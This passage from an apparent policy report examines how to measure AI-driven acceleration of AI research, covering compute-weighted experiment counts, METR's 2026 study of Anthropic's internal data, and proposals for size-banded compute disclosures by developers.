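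Weighting each run by the size of its model could produce a bigger change, but the direction depends on how long the runs were. If Astra-class models were ten times as large as the others, the possibilities would include:

| How long the runs were | Astra run's GPU-hours relative to another run | Change in the count weighted by model size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal GPU-hours per run | 1 | −42% |
| Equal numbers of tokens per run | 10 | −2% |
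| Tokens in proportion to model size | 100 | +15% |

The tenfold difference is hypothetical, and the last two rows also depend on the assumption that both classes used their chips equally efficiently. They still show why model size is a poor substitute for run-level compute when researchers move between models.

None of these percentages measures how much less the researchers learned. If OpenAI had allocated its chips well, moving a few GPUs would have made little difference to learning, because the last GPU-hour on Astra would have been worth about as much as the last one elsewhere. But this shift moved about 13% of all the GPUs in the analysis. As researchers cancelled more Astra work, they would have had to give up increasingly valuable runs, and the extra runs on other models would have become less valuable. The loss in learning could easily have been larger than 2%.

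The starting point also wasn't normal research, because OpenAI intended to use most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August to test safety and security improvements. The loss from cancelling such tests would differ from the loss from cancelling experiments meant to improve the model. OpenAI reports that researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra, so they at least expected the replacement work to have some value.

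### METR's study inside Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine whether its research is producing better models faster. METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 staff and published its findings on 5 November. METR also published a review that day of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research, according to METR's *Updates*. METR judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

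The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI systems. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

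This measures the results of research, so splitting runs or launching thousands of pointless ones can't raise it directly. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models. Before METR included the newest ones, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7.

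METR attributes roughly 80% of the present acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. If that share holds for the 1.9-fold speedup, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

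METR had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited past research on how badly people judge their own gains from AI. After a survey that found a fourfold gain, Redwood Research suggested publishing the exact question and how long people had spent answering it.

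The same respondents can give different answers depending on how a question is worded. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Experiment counts are more like the speed estimate because they measure how much work people do, not how useful it is.

Anthropic's different measures can now be compared, although they cover different periods:

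| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2021–2024 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | about 12 times | working without AI |
| Growth of the capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | its earlier rate |

Treating the increase in code as an increase in the speed of progress would have given an estimate about four times too high, and treating the staff estimates that way would have given one about six times too high.

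The figures could still be compatible if research depends on compute as well as labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a 12-fold rise in every researcher's output would make research 3.9 times as fast on the same chips, which is above METR's range. A 1.7-fold speed-up would require each researcher to achieve about 2.6 times as much, which fits Kwa's conclusion that the increase in code implies an uplift of more than 2.

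The agreement may be partly luck. The calculation assumes that progress on the index is proportional to research effort. If improvements are getting harder to find, researchers would need a larger uplift to produce the same acceleration. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the 2.6 comes from comparing two periods that both had some AI help, while Kwa's baseline is mostly code written with very little AI help.

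### Whether experiment compute held Anthropic back

METR found no evidence that limits on experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic progress would significantly slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. However, METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

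This is some evidence against the view that extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments. If that view were right, AI assistance could hardly account for most of the acceleration unless experiment compute had also grown much faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but its published finding doesn't cover experiment compute. Anthropic could have trained its main models on the usual schedule and still bought many more chips for research.

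Experiment compute may still be valuable even if it isn't a bottleneck. A developer with enough chips to continue at its present pace might progress faster with twice as many. The finding therefore doesn't justify setting α to zero.

METR had access to Anthropic data that included headcount, lines of code, spending on agents and training compute. The public summary of this data mentions neither a count of experiments nor a breakdown of research compute by run size. METR may still have seen them, because Anthropic redacted the detailed list.

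METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies it works with have given it free use of their models.

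Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other developers accelerate. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

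### Proposals for regular reporting

Chan and colleagues propose that developers regularly track several measures, because no single one captures the automation of research perfectly. Measures they consider relatively straightforward for companies include the number of researchers, the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

The distribution of compute is the most useful of these for weighting experiments. If a developer reported how much of its computing went to experiments, final training runs and serving users, outsiders would know its total research compute. If they also knew the size of its largest run, they could calculate a frontier-equivalent count. They couldn't calculate a weighted count at values of α between 0 and 1, because that requires the sizes of the individual runs.

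The capital share would also help, because Cunningham and colleagues' method weights the growth of each input by its share of spending. The method requires the capital share but doesn't require a count of experiments.

To address concerns about confidentiality, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive figures only to auditors or key government officials, and that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. Weighted counts suit this well because each is a sum over runs, so a government could add the companies' figures if they all used the same reference chip. However, an industry total would hide a sudden acceleration at one company. With only a few large developers, each could also subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

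No developer is known to publish a compute-weighted count of its experiments. METR's *Notes* lists a guide to four sets of rules for frontier developers: the EU's Code of Practice and three US state laws (California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act). None is known to require such a count. OpenAI argued in its September post that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. It said it would continue reporting "even without such a requirement", which suggests it knew of no existing requirement.

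### The smallest useful disclosure

A developer could start by publishing its number of runs and their total GPU-hours for each quarter. These give the apparent speed-up at α = 0 and α = 1, but they don't reliably indicate the speed-up at values in between. For the invented developer that dropped two large runs and added 7,000 small ones, the speed-up was 7.4 at α = 0 and 1.0 at α = 1. Their geometric mean is 2.7, but the correct figure at α = 0.5 was 4.1.

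Outsiders need the same two numbers for each range of run sizes. If n is the number of runs in a size band and C is the GPU-hours they used together, the weighted count is approximately

W(α) ≈ Σ n^(1−α) × C^α

where the sum is over the bands. The formula treats every run in a band as having the average size. With bands that each cover a tenfold range, it overstates W(0.5) by at most 17%, and by about 5% if run sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Much of this error cancels when we compare two quarters. Seven bands would cover everything from 1 GPU-hour to 10 million, so a developer would have to publish only 14 numbers a quarter.

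It wouldn't even have to reveal how many runs it did or how many chips it had. Multiplying every n by one secret constant and every C by another changes W by the same factor in both quarters, so the apparent speed-up stays the same. The invented developer could set its first-quarter totals to 100 and publish this:

| Size band | Runs before | Runs after | Compute before | Compute after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
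| Small | 90.6 | 724.6 | 3.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 9.1 | 11.8 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Large | 0.4 | 0.2 | 64.5 | 32.3 |

At α = 0.5, each band contributes the square root of runs times compute. The total rises from about 39 to 161, which gives the correct speed-up of 4.1. Readers who prefer a different α can use the same table.

The table would still reveal how fast the developer's research compute was growing and whether the developer was moving towards larger runs. A competitor might guess from this that a new model was coming. The developer could reduce that risk by merging its top few bands or delaying publication by six months. Merging bands doesn't affect the results at α = 0 or α = 1, but it makes the results for values in between less accurate.

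For the numbers to mean the same thing each quarter, the developer would also have to publish a few rules and keep to them:

- which jobs count as runs, and whether evaluations are among them
- how it treats failed runs and joins the pieces of interrupted ones
- how it converts hours on different chips
- how many people did at least one experiment, and how many work in research altogether

The number of people can also be an index that starts at 100. With this index and the table, outsiders could calculate experiments per active experimenter and per researcher, and see how the size of those experiments had changed.

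A developer that keeps its constants secret could cheat by changing them between quarters, so someone with access to the logs would have to check that they stayed the same. METR's study shows that at least one developer will let an outside organisation see far more sensitive data than this.
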